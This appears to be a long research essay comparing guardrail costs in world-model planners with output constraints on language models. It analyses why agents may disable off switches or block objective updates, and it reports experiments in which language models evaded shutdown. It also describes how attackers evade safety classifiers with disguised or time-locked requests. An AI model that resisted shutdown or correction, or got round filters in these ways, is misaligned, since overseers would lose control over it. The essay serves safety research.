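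The robot can also avoid shutdown without touching the switch, for example by locking a door behind it or taking a corridor where nobody can reach it. If either option costs 0.05 and the guardrail does not cover it, the robot will choose it even at the original task value of 1. A higher guardrail cost on the switch would not prevent this. Designers would have to list every way of avoiding shutdown, or add a cost for making shutdown less likely, which is much harder to measure than contact with a switch.

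### When a planner has a reason to avoid shutdown

The calculation depends on three conditions:

1. The world model represents the intervention. If nobody ever used the switch in the training recordings, the model may predict no chance of shutdown, and disabling the switch then has no benefit.
2. The planning horizon covers it. If the robot plans five seconds ahead and the person will reach the switch in twenty, shutdown does not affect the cost of any plan.
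3. Some available action can prevent it. If the switch cuts the power from another building and the robot cannot affect it, the risk of shutdown adds the same 0.1 to every plan.

Current latent planners probably do not meet all three conditions. The robot recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC probably show few people reaching for an emergency stop, and it searches only over small arm movements. SafeDreamer's planner has a short horizon, and nobody in its simulated tasks tries to switch it off. The fact that these planners don't resist shutdown is therefore weak evidence about more capable ones. LeCun wants world models that predict people's behaviour and planners that work over long periods, and both would bring planners closer to meeting the first two conditions.

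In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which three leading language models evaded an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. However, these models do not choose their actions by minimising an explicit cost.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's example has one task, but other researchers have tried to show that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most tasks. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hall with nine rooms and stay in any one of them for good. If ten different rewards are assigned at random to the nine rooms and the off state, a patient agent will go wherever the reward is highest. The off state has the highest reward in one case out of ten, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other nine.

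Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove a general version of this. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and the average is over possible reward functions. Power is therefore the ability to do well at many different goals. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, moving to the state with more options also tends to be optimal. Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent never leaves, so optimal policies tend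 to avoid it.

Turner and colleagues stress that their results cover optimal policies in finite environments, while learned policies are rarely optimal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the goals an agent might have learned that are consistent with its training. Under simplifying assumptions, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation, and $n$ grows with the number of alternative states the agent can reach and keep revisiting.

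Thorstad criticises the use of such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection matters for arguments about catastrophe, but not for premise 6, which is false if an agent avoids shutdown.

His other objections are to the counting. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there. If they really would, designers could easily solve the shutdown problem. If they wouldn't, because all the states in Dreamland are much the same to them, then the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent will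 do.

Thorstad also denies that a designed agent's reward function is like a random draw from all possible reward functions. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one. Designers choose an agent's goals, and the theorems don't account for those choices.

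This is a good reason not to read $n/(n+1)$ as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on the count. Once designers have chosen a cost based on distance to a goal, a robot that stops halfway has a higher cost than one that arrives, and the inequality above determines whether it will disable the switch.

Thorstad adds that a highly intelligent agent would probably understand why disempowering people is wrong. This is less reassuring for LeCun's design, where that understanding would be part of the world model but the planner would choose between plans by their cost. It could correctly predict that people will object if it disables the switch, and disable it anyway, unless the cost includes a term for their objection.

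### Compensating an agent for being stopped

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a "corrigible" agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and build only successors that also obey. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal task.

Making shutdown cheap does not achieve this. If being off costs nothing and delivering the coffee takes effort worth 0.05, the robot does best by pressing its own button. *Utility indifference*, an idea from Stuart Armstrong that Soares and colleagues developed, sets the cost of shutdown so that the robot gains nothing either way. Written in costs, the objective is

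$$C = \begin{cases} C_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ C_S + \theta & \text{if someone does,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \mathbb{E}[C_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[C_S \mid \text{press}].$$

$C_N$ is the normal task cost, and $C_S$ is low if the robot shuts down properly. The correction $\theta$ makes the expected cost the same whether or not the switch is pressed. If the delivery has an expected cost of 0.05, the robot's expected cost is 0.05 whatever the chance of shutdown, so disabling the switch would only add 0.02 to that cost.

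The correction has to be accurate. If the robot's estimate of $\theta$ is too high by 0.3, a 10% chance of shutdown adds 0.03 to its expected cost, so it would disable the switch if doing so added only 0.02. If the estimate is too low, the robot can lower its expected cost by getting itself switched off.

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that even exact compensation can fail. In one of his examples, the agent receives compensation once it reaches a state where people can press the button. It accepts shutdown if avoiding that state would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so earns even a trivial extra reward. Carey suggests that an agent might find another use for the button's physical parts. For the same reason, it may build successors that have no button. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times leaves its choice undefined. Requiring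 it to defer to people whenever it is indifferent would leave it with almost no autonomy, because it would defer in every state where it could be switched off.

### Treating the off switch as information

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give the robot a positive reason to keep its switch. The robot tries to maximise the value of its actions to a human, but it is uncertain what that value is. It can act immediately, which has a value $U$ to the human that may be negative. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The robot's incentive to wait is

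$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$.

For example, the robot may believe that its delivery is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, perhaps because the coffee drinker could be allergic to the milk. Acting immediately is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on average. A rational human who knows whether the drinker is allergic will block only a harmful delivery, so waiting is worth 0.9 on average and $\Delta$ is 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative with a rational human and is positive whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

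The result changes if the human makes mistakes and the robot is nearly certain. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and the robot is 99.9% sure that the delivery is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.994 and waiting about 0.899, so the robot bypasses the switch. Bypassing it can be the right choice, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, but it is dangerous if the robot is certain and wrong.

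Carey's reply concerns such an error. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value the risky action has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores an outcome worth −50 as 54. In 5% of games, the robot has this error and the risky action is worth −50, so the robot takes that action and ignores the order to shut down. These games lower the average result by 2.5. The human can earn at most 2 in any game, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

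If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that starts the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. The average becomes negative again if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the human can't switch it off. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small verified module rather than on a correct description of everything people might value.

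*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recognised. If the robot can learn what people want another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

LeCun's planner would get little benefit from this approach without a substantial redesign. Its guardrail costs are fixed and known, so someone reaching for the off switch gives the planner no information about them. The planner would have to predict how the person's decision would change its estimate of the right cost and use that prediction when comparing plans, which requires more than averaging several possible cost functions.

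### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to identify which assumptions lead to shutdown resistance. In his theorem, as Thorstad presents it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

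A guardrail cost on touching the switch violates the last of these assumptions because it penalises interference itself. LeCun's answer to Russell is therefore compatible with the theorem, but whether it works depends on how heavily the guardrail is weighted and which ways of interfering it covers.

Thorstad suggests another way out, in which an agent might prefer to continue unless someone asks it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. In a planner, this preference could be a large cost for continuing after a stop request. The coffee robot would then stop when asked, but stopping would still leave the coffee undelivered, so the robot would have a reason to stay out of earshot.

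Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown happens at different times. The agent compares plans separately for each possible shutdown time $k$. It rejects plan $B$ in favour of plan $A$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid A, \text{stopped at } k] \le \mathbb{E}[C \mid B, \text{stopped at } k] \quad \text{for every } k,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $k$. Paying 0.02 to jam the switch raises the cost at every shutdown time, so the robot leaves the switch alone. A longer working life does not make up for the payment, because the robot never compares a long life with a short one.

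A single cost number cannot represent such preferences. It ranks any two plans with different costs, and if two plans have the same cost, a slight improvement to either one makes it rank higher. LeCun's planner would need a different rule for choosing between plans.

The rule can also prevent useful precautions. Suppose a puddle could short-circuit the robot, and its designers count this as a shutdown. A detour adds 0.01 to the cost at every shutdown time, so the robot drives through the puddle. If jamming the switch somehow lowered the cost at every shutdown time, the same rule would make the robot jam it. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that developers need better evidence of catastrophic shutdown resistance to judge whether the loss is justified.

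### Ranking obedience above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a similar priority but approximates it with a weighted sum:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_{\text{defer}} + \alpha_2 U_{\text{switch}} + \alpha_3 U_{\text{truth}} + \alpha_4 U_{\text{caution}} + \alpha_5 U_{\text{task}}.$$

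The agent earns the first utility by waiting for human approval instead of acting or switching itself off. The second falls if the off switch becomes less likely to work, and the third falls if the agent lies. The fourth penalises actions that change what the agent could later achieve on a range of other goals, and the fifth measures success at the task. Fixed weights can work because the task utility always lies between $-B$ and $B$, just as a cap on the task cost lets a fixed weight work for an ordinary penalty.

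If $B$ is 1 and any loss of future options counts as a full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions. If the smallest loss counts as only 0.01 points, the weight on caution must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an optimal agent in a one-step game always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

The proof also covers learned utilities and imperfect planning. The probability of a failure per decision is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines the learning and planning errors and $C$ depends on the weights. For the weights above, $C$ is 2.33, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 limits the probability to about 0.23%.

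The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. The gain from behaving safely now has to exceed anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving. Nayebi states that designers can ensure this by raising the weights if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3, and must otherwise clip the rewards. The ordering of the weights seems to require an even smaller $\gamma$. The safety margin for caution is below $\alpha_4$, but it must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of weights that is itself more than $4\alpha_4$. This is possible only if

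$$\gamma < \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

An agent with such a discount factor almost ignores anything more than a step or two ahead. The bound on failure also grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step, so at the tenth step it is more than 387 million times as large as at the first.

Asking for approval can be a burden, because a robot that acts every half-second would need approval just as often unless one approval could cover a whole plan. Approval also protects people only if they use it well. Nayebi gives an example in which the agent meets every condition but the overseer approves everything, including harmful actions. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a shutdown problem as solved only if the expected result for the human is not negative, so an obedient agent can still fail their test.

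### Changing the cost of a running agent

An agent that accepts shutdown may still resist a change to its objective. Let $C$ be its present cost and $C'$ the cost its designers want to install. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the behaviours that minimise each of them. Judged by the present cost,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\pi')] \ge \mathbb{E}[C(\pi)],$$

because $\pi$ is by definition the best behaviour under $C$. The agent has a reason to prevent the change whenever the difference is greater than the cost of preventing it.

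Suppose the coffee robot's designers want it to stay one metre away from people instead of half a metre, and the longer routes add 0.02 to the present cost of each delivery. Blocking the update costs 0.1. A planner that considers only the current delivery will accept the update, but one that considers more than five deliveries will block it. The new guardrail is better for people, but the present cost does not include that benefit.

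Scoring plans by the present cost also removes one reason for a planner to rewrite its own objective. Nayebi describes an action that permanently replaces an agent's rewards with a very high constant, and shows that an agent maximising whatever reward it receives will take that action. A planner that scores the results by its present cost lacks this reason, because its later actions would no longer serve that cost. But this scoring also gives the planner a reason to oppose changes by its designers. Thorstad reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's result that preserving current goals is one of the few aims agents are likely to share when little is assumed about their designers.

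Designers can weaken this incentive by timing the change. If they update the robot after it delivers one cup and before it receives the next task, it has no unfinished delivery to give it a reason to resist. This is LeCun's first answer to Russell, and it works for tasks that end but not for open-ended ones, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee.

The way current planners search also makes them easier to correct. They compare action sequences as if they will carry out every action themselves, so a future change of objective affects the comparison only if the world model predicts its effects. A world model that has never encountered such a change is unlikely to predict those effects. After many updates to the objective, however, it might learn that the robot's behaviour changes whenever an engineer connects a laptop.

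A short horizon gives less protection in LeCun's full architecture. The critic estimates costs beyond the horizon, and if its training data include interventions that led to high costs, it may assign a high cost to the moments before them. The robot could then avoid an engineer with a laptop even if it plans only a few seconds ahead. Designers could leave interrupted runs out of the critic's training data, but a higher level that plans hours ahead could still predict the update directly.

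LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would be easier to control than people because engineers can physically modify a machine's firmware. This is a good argument for a robot arm that can't reach its own power switch or software, but a weaker one for an agent that can write code or operate other machines, because such an agent has many more ways to interfere with an update.

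## Constraints on language-model outputs and what they guarantee

LeCun considers large language models uncontrollable and presents guardrail costs as an alternative to the way developers try to control them. *Output constraints* restrict the text or tool calls these models produce. Developers have attacked and measured these constraints far more than anyone has tested guardrail costs.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Developers can therefore intervene by changing the probabilities through training, restricting the choice of tokens during generation, or checking the prompt and the response with separate software.

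### Training a model to avoid harmful responses

The standard training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model $R$ to predict which one they will prefer. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

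A response whose reward is 2 points higher should therefore win 88% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

A single reward mixes helpfulness with safety, though the two often conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings. People also labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, so the cost model learned to give safe responses a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. Designers can therefore use zero as a limit.

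The goal was to maximise the expected reward while keeping

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They enforced this limit with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. Averaging makes the problem solvable but weakens the promise. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit for any $d$ up to 0.4 while one response in ten is harmful.

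Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model with no safety training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the final model more helpful. They also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the adjustable multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best two weights improved both less than the adjustable multiplier did.

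The cost model can score harm wrongly, as a learned guardrail cost can. In the third round, it disagreed with the human safety labels on about 14% of test responses. The labels were uncertain too, since people who ranked the safety of the same responses agreed only about two thirds of the time. Training that lowers the computed cost cannot correct harms that the model scores wrongly.

Researchers have since changed the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), *HC-RLHF* replaces the constraint on the average with one that holds with high statistical confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

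Commercial models now have much lower failure rates on ordinary tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, responded acceptably to 99.78% of test requests that break the company's rules. It refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. A million requests like those in the first test would still produce about 2,200 failures, and that test doesn't measure how often the model fails when someone tries to get around its training.

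After training, nothing computes the cost when the model responds, as with the policy in LeCun's architecture that acts without planning. LeCun's complaint about fine-tuning is therefore fair for this kind of constraint. The only assurance for such a constraint is a measured failure rate.

### Grammars that guarantee form

The most reliable output constraint applies during generation. Developers write a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. The software assigns zero probability to every token that would make a valid ending impossible, so the model cannot produce an invalid string, whatever it has learned.

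Suppose a language model controls the coffee robot by writing commands such as "move 2 metres at speed 0.5", and the grammar allows speeds only up to 1. The model cannot request a speed of 3, even if a user persuades it to try. This guarantee holds without a learned cost or any assumption about the user, as long as the software is correct and the response doesn't reach its length limit halfway through a command.

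The method also prevents planning into a dead end. The strings that still have a valid ending form a safe set for text, because from each of them some next token either completes a valid string or leads to another string in the set. Designers can compute this set exactly for common kinds of grammar, since adding a token always produces the old text plus that token, but they can rarely compute a safe set exactly for a robot.

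But a grammar checks only the form of a command, so it accepts "Move 2 metres at speed 0.5" even if someone is standing a metre away. If a permitted tool runs any program the model writes, a grammar for the tool call rules out very little. Grammars work best when the form of a command already limits its possible effects, as a cap on each movement does for a robot arm.

### Searching for a response within a safety budget

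Developers can also search for a response with a low learned cost, which makes text generation a planning problem. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each response has a safety budget $d$. If $c_t$ is the safety cost of token $t$, the remaining budget $z_t$ changes by

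$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, passages that cost 4 and 5 leave 1, so another passage with a cost of 2 would overspend.

The objective is the ordinary task cost while some budget remains, and infinite once the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues prove that if an optimal way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. Any positive chance of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average, because a harmless response can't make up for a harmful one.

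The theorem also requires that safety costs are never negative and that the model's internal state contains everything needed to compute the costs and predict the next state. Most importantly, it applies to an optimal choice of tokens, which the software doesn't find. The practical version samples several continuations from the language model, uses a small trained network to predict whether each will stay within budget, and keeps the best. It also replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one.

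Ji and colleagues tested this version on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The responses stayed within a budget of 10 in 91.04% of tests with Alpaca and in all tests with Beaver. The search failed more often with Alpaca, probably because that model generated too few safe continuations. A sampling planner can miss a safe plan in the same way. Training and search therefore work better together than either alone.

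Both results rely on a cost model from Dai and colleagues to classify each response as safe or unsafe, so neither measures harm directly. Searching for responses with a low predicted cost can favour those whose cost the model underestimates, so the real safety rates may be lower. Ji and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks and leave open whether their guarantee covers such attacks.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation. Developers can therefore change the balance without retraining the model, but they still rely on learned scores.

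### Classifiers on prompts and responses

A third kind of constraint is a *classifier*, a separate model that blocks prompts or responses it judges harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in some field.

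In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers could get past the older classifiers by disguising a request or response so that neither looked harmful by itself. The disguises often made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced the model's accuracy from 74% to 32%, but another reduced it only to 49%, so attackers may find others that do less damage.

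The researchers therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the response together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier screen all exchanges and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final system, a *linear probe* does the screening. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the language model as it writes. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced those numbers. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

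Paid attackers tried to get each system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
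|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the rewards for attackers along the way. No attack on the final system answered all eight questions in enough detail. No attack did so in the paid tests of the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts working outside those tests found universal jailbreaks for it, using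 automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The probability that a harmful response gets through depends on how many people attack the system, how skilled they are and how long they keep trying, so these figures don't measure it. A more direct miss rate comes from a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. About 1.4% of those attacks succeeded against the best probe working alone, but new attacks could succeed more often.

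The refusal rate also needs careful interpretation. At 0.05%, the final system would refuse 500 exchanges in a million, but some of those refusals would be correct. The rate for specialists could also be much higher than the average over all traffic. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered in 42% of cases on a benchmark called FrontierBench before the company revised them for Claude Opus 5, and in 5% afterwards.

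Developers usually combine several constraints. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI trains its Astra model to refuse harmful requests for help with cyberattacks, adds further protections against misuse, and monitors the model so that OpenAI can stop unauthorised activity. If training and a classifier each failed independently in 1% of cases, both would fail in one case in 10,000. However, an attacker looks for the cases in which both fail, much as a planner's search can find the errors in its world model.

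Constraints also work only when they are in use. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that at least some of those safeguards were not applied to the agents that carried it out.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Safety training can make harmful responses very rare without making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, some prompt can bring the harmful behaviour back.

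They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

in which $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad part. Training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the style of whichever part was more likely to have produced it. Suppose each sentence typical of $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by at least $\beta$ on average. To bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's behaviour, or make it worse, a prompt needs about

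$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20, the bad part has an initial weight of about two in a billion. With $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 2.6 sentences are enough. Reducing $\alpha$ by another factor of a thousand adds only 0.7 sentences. These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama family of models.

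The proof doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ is zero. It also assumes that the bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not every mixture meets these conditions. The proof also assumes that there is no separate classifier between the user and the model.

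Wolf and colleagues also consider other defences. Choosing the best-behaved of $n$ responses adds only $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Starting the conversation with an instruction to behave well adds a number roughly proportional to the instruction's length.

Experiments tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so a second version, trained to behave badly, was used in place of $P_-$. The original model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The tests used personality and opinion traits such as agreeableness, so they show that the mechanism can work but not that it unlocks every dangerous ability. Newer models may also have different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

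### Harmful prompts that outside filters cannot catch

A classifier could still block a prompt that defeats the training. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that this cannot always work if the classifier is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.

The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but require a minimum amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and makes the resulting prompt look like an innocent one. The language model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must either allow both or block both.

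The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved. It also requires enough variety among innocent prompts to hide a harmful one. Ball and colleagues construct a language model for which every fast filter fails, but they don't prove that any commercial model has this property. If these assumptions hold, a regulator cannot rely on a single fast outside filter to work for every possible model.

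The filter might instead check the response. Ball and colleagues prove a second limit for this case, which applies even to filters that run longer than the language model. They construct both a model and a measure of harm, and evaluating that measure takes far more computation than the filter can perform. The result therefore concerns harms that are hard to recognise, such as a business plan with damaging consequences years later. A filter may well recognise plain instructions for a weapon, and the theorem does not rule this out.

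A planner can have the same difficulty, because a guardrail cost that is quick to compute may miss harm that would take a long calculation to find. A planner has an advantage only if its world model predicts that harm.

Filters that use the language model's own computations, such as Anthropic's linear probe, which reads numbers from inside the model, avoid an assumption of the first theorem. The probe adds little computation only because the model has already done most of what it needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the probe must miss a disguised request, though it still might.

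Ball and colleagues also tested two published filters on 1,097 known attack prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them, and ShieldGemma, which was built for the same purpose, missed 79%. Both filters are small and date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the newest commercial systems.

### Do errors grow with every token?

LeCun's own argument against language models does not depend on attackers. In his Harvard lecture, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a response of $n$ tokens is correct is then

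$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.001, a response of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The calculation is right, but it assumes the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before. In real text, errors can cluster. A model may get much of an answer wrong if it misunderstands the question, and may make no errors on an easy one. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens and an average of one wrong token each. If the errors are independent, 37% of responses contain none. If instead one response in 20 contains 20 errors and the others contain none, the average is the same but 95% of responses have no errors.

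The formula also assumes that a response can never become correct again after an error. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation may notice it, correct it and still reach the right answer. Suppose a response on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability $r$. After many tokens, the probability of being on the right track settles at

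$$\frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, this is 91%, however long the response is. LeCun could reply that a response the model can still repair never left the set of correct answers. But $e$ would then count only errors that the model never repairs, and might be far below 0.001. The formula doesn't estimate $e$, so it doesn't show that long responses must fail.

The case for guaranteed constraints is more convincing for safety than for correctness, because some safety errors can't be undone. A model can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it can't take back a dangerous instruction that someone has read or restore a deleted file that has no backup. If a model responded harmfully to 2.45% of dangerous prompts, independently each time, it would have only an 8% chance of responding to 100 of them without harm.

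The same calculation applies to a planner, whose chance of violating a guardrail also grows with each step. A planner can correct some errors by replanning, but a language model can also revise its work, and Ji and colleagues show that software can search through its possible continuations. LeCun's formula is therefore not a reason to prefer one design over the other. Which design is safer depends on how often each makes an error that it can't undo.

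### How the two approaches compare

| | Guardrail costs in a planner | Output constraints on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What they score | Predicted states of the world | Text, tool calls or numbers inside the model |
| Hard or soft | Soft as weighted costs, hard if the planner rejects every plan over a limit | Soft in training, hard for grammars and for classifiers that block |
| What the guarantee is relative to | The world model and the guardrail cost | The rules of a grammar, or a learned cost for an ideal search with a safety budget; only test results for training and classifiers |
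| Under deliberate manipulation | Largely untested; misleading sensor data or goals could defeat them | Heavily tested; attackers have defeated training and classifiers, but a correctly built grammar still guarantees form |
| Ease of revision | Easy for a formula; learned costs need new examples and training | Easy for grammars and classifier thresholds; changes to the model's behaviour need more training |

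The main advantage of guardrail costs is that they score consequences. The command "open valve 3" can be routine at most times but disastrous while someone is repairing the pipe. A text classifier can tell the difference only if the conversation mentions the repair. A planner could predict that the pipe would flood and reject the command, if its sensors detect the repair and its world model is accurate. Some developers try to give language-model agents a similar check by predicting the results of their actions.

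Language models have an advantage when no good option exists, because they can nearly always refuse or stop writing, which is usually harmless in a conversation. A car on a railway crossing or a drone over water can't safely stop, so a planner needs a safe set as well as a guardrail. A language model that controls machinery loses much of this advantage.

The two approaches also differ in how much is known about their failures. Attackers made nearly 1.7 million attempts on the four Anthropic systems in the table above, while Nakamura and colleagues tested their simulated latent safety filter in 50 runs with no attacker. The lack of known attacks on planners is therefore weak evidence that they would resist one. An attacker could place an object in a scene to make the encoder represent the scene incorrectly, and changes as simple as a new background colour already cause JEPA planners to fail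 at their tasks.

Rules outside the language model are often the easiest to revise. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it kept the safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, but began letting users at all access levels search source code for security flaws. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, where attackers use it more often.

LeCun's contrast between safety "by design" and safety by fine-tuning applies to only some of these methods. A grammar limits a language model's output by design, whatever the model has learned. A guardrail cost that relies on a learned classifier can fail on unfamiliar cases for the same reasons as a classifier that checks text.

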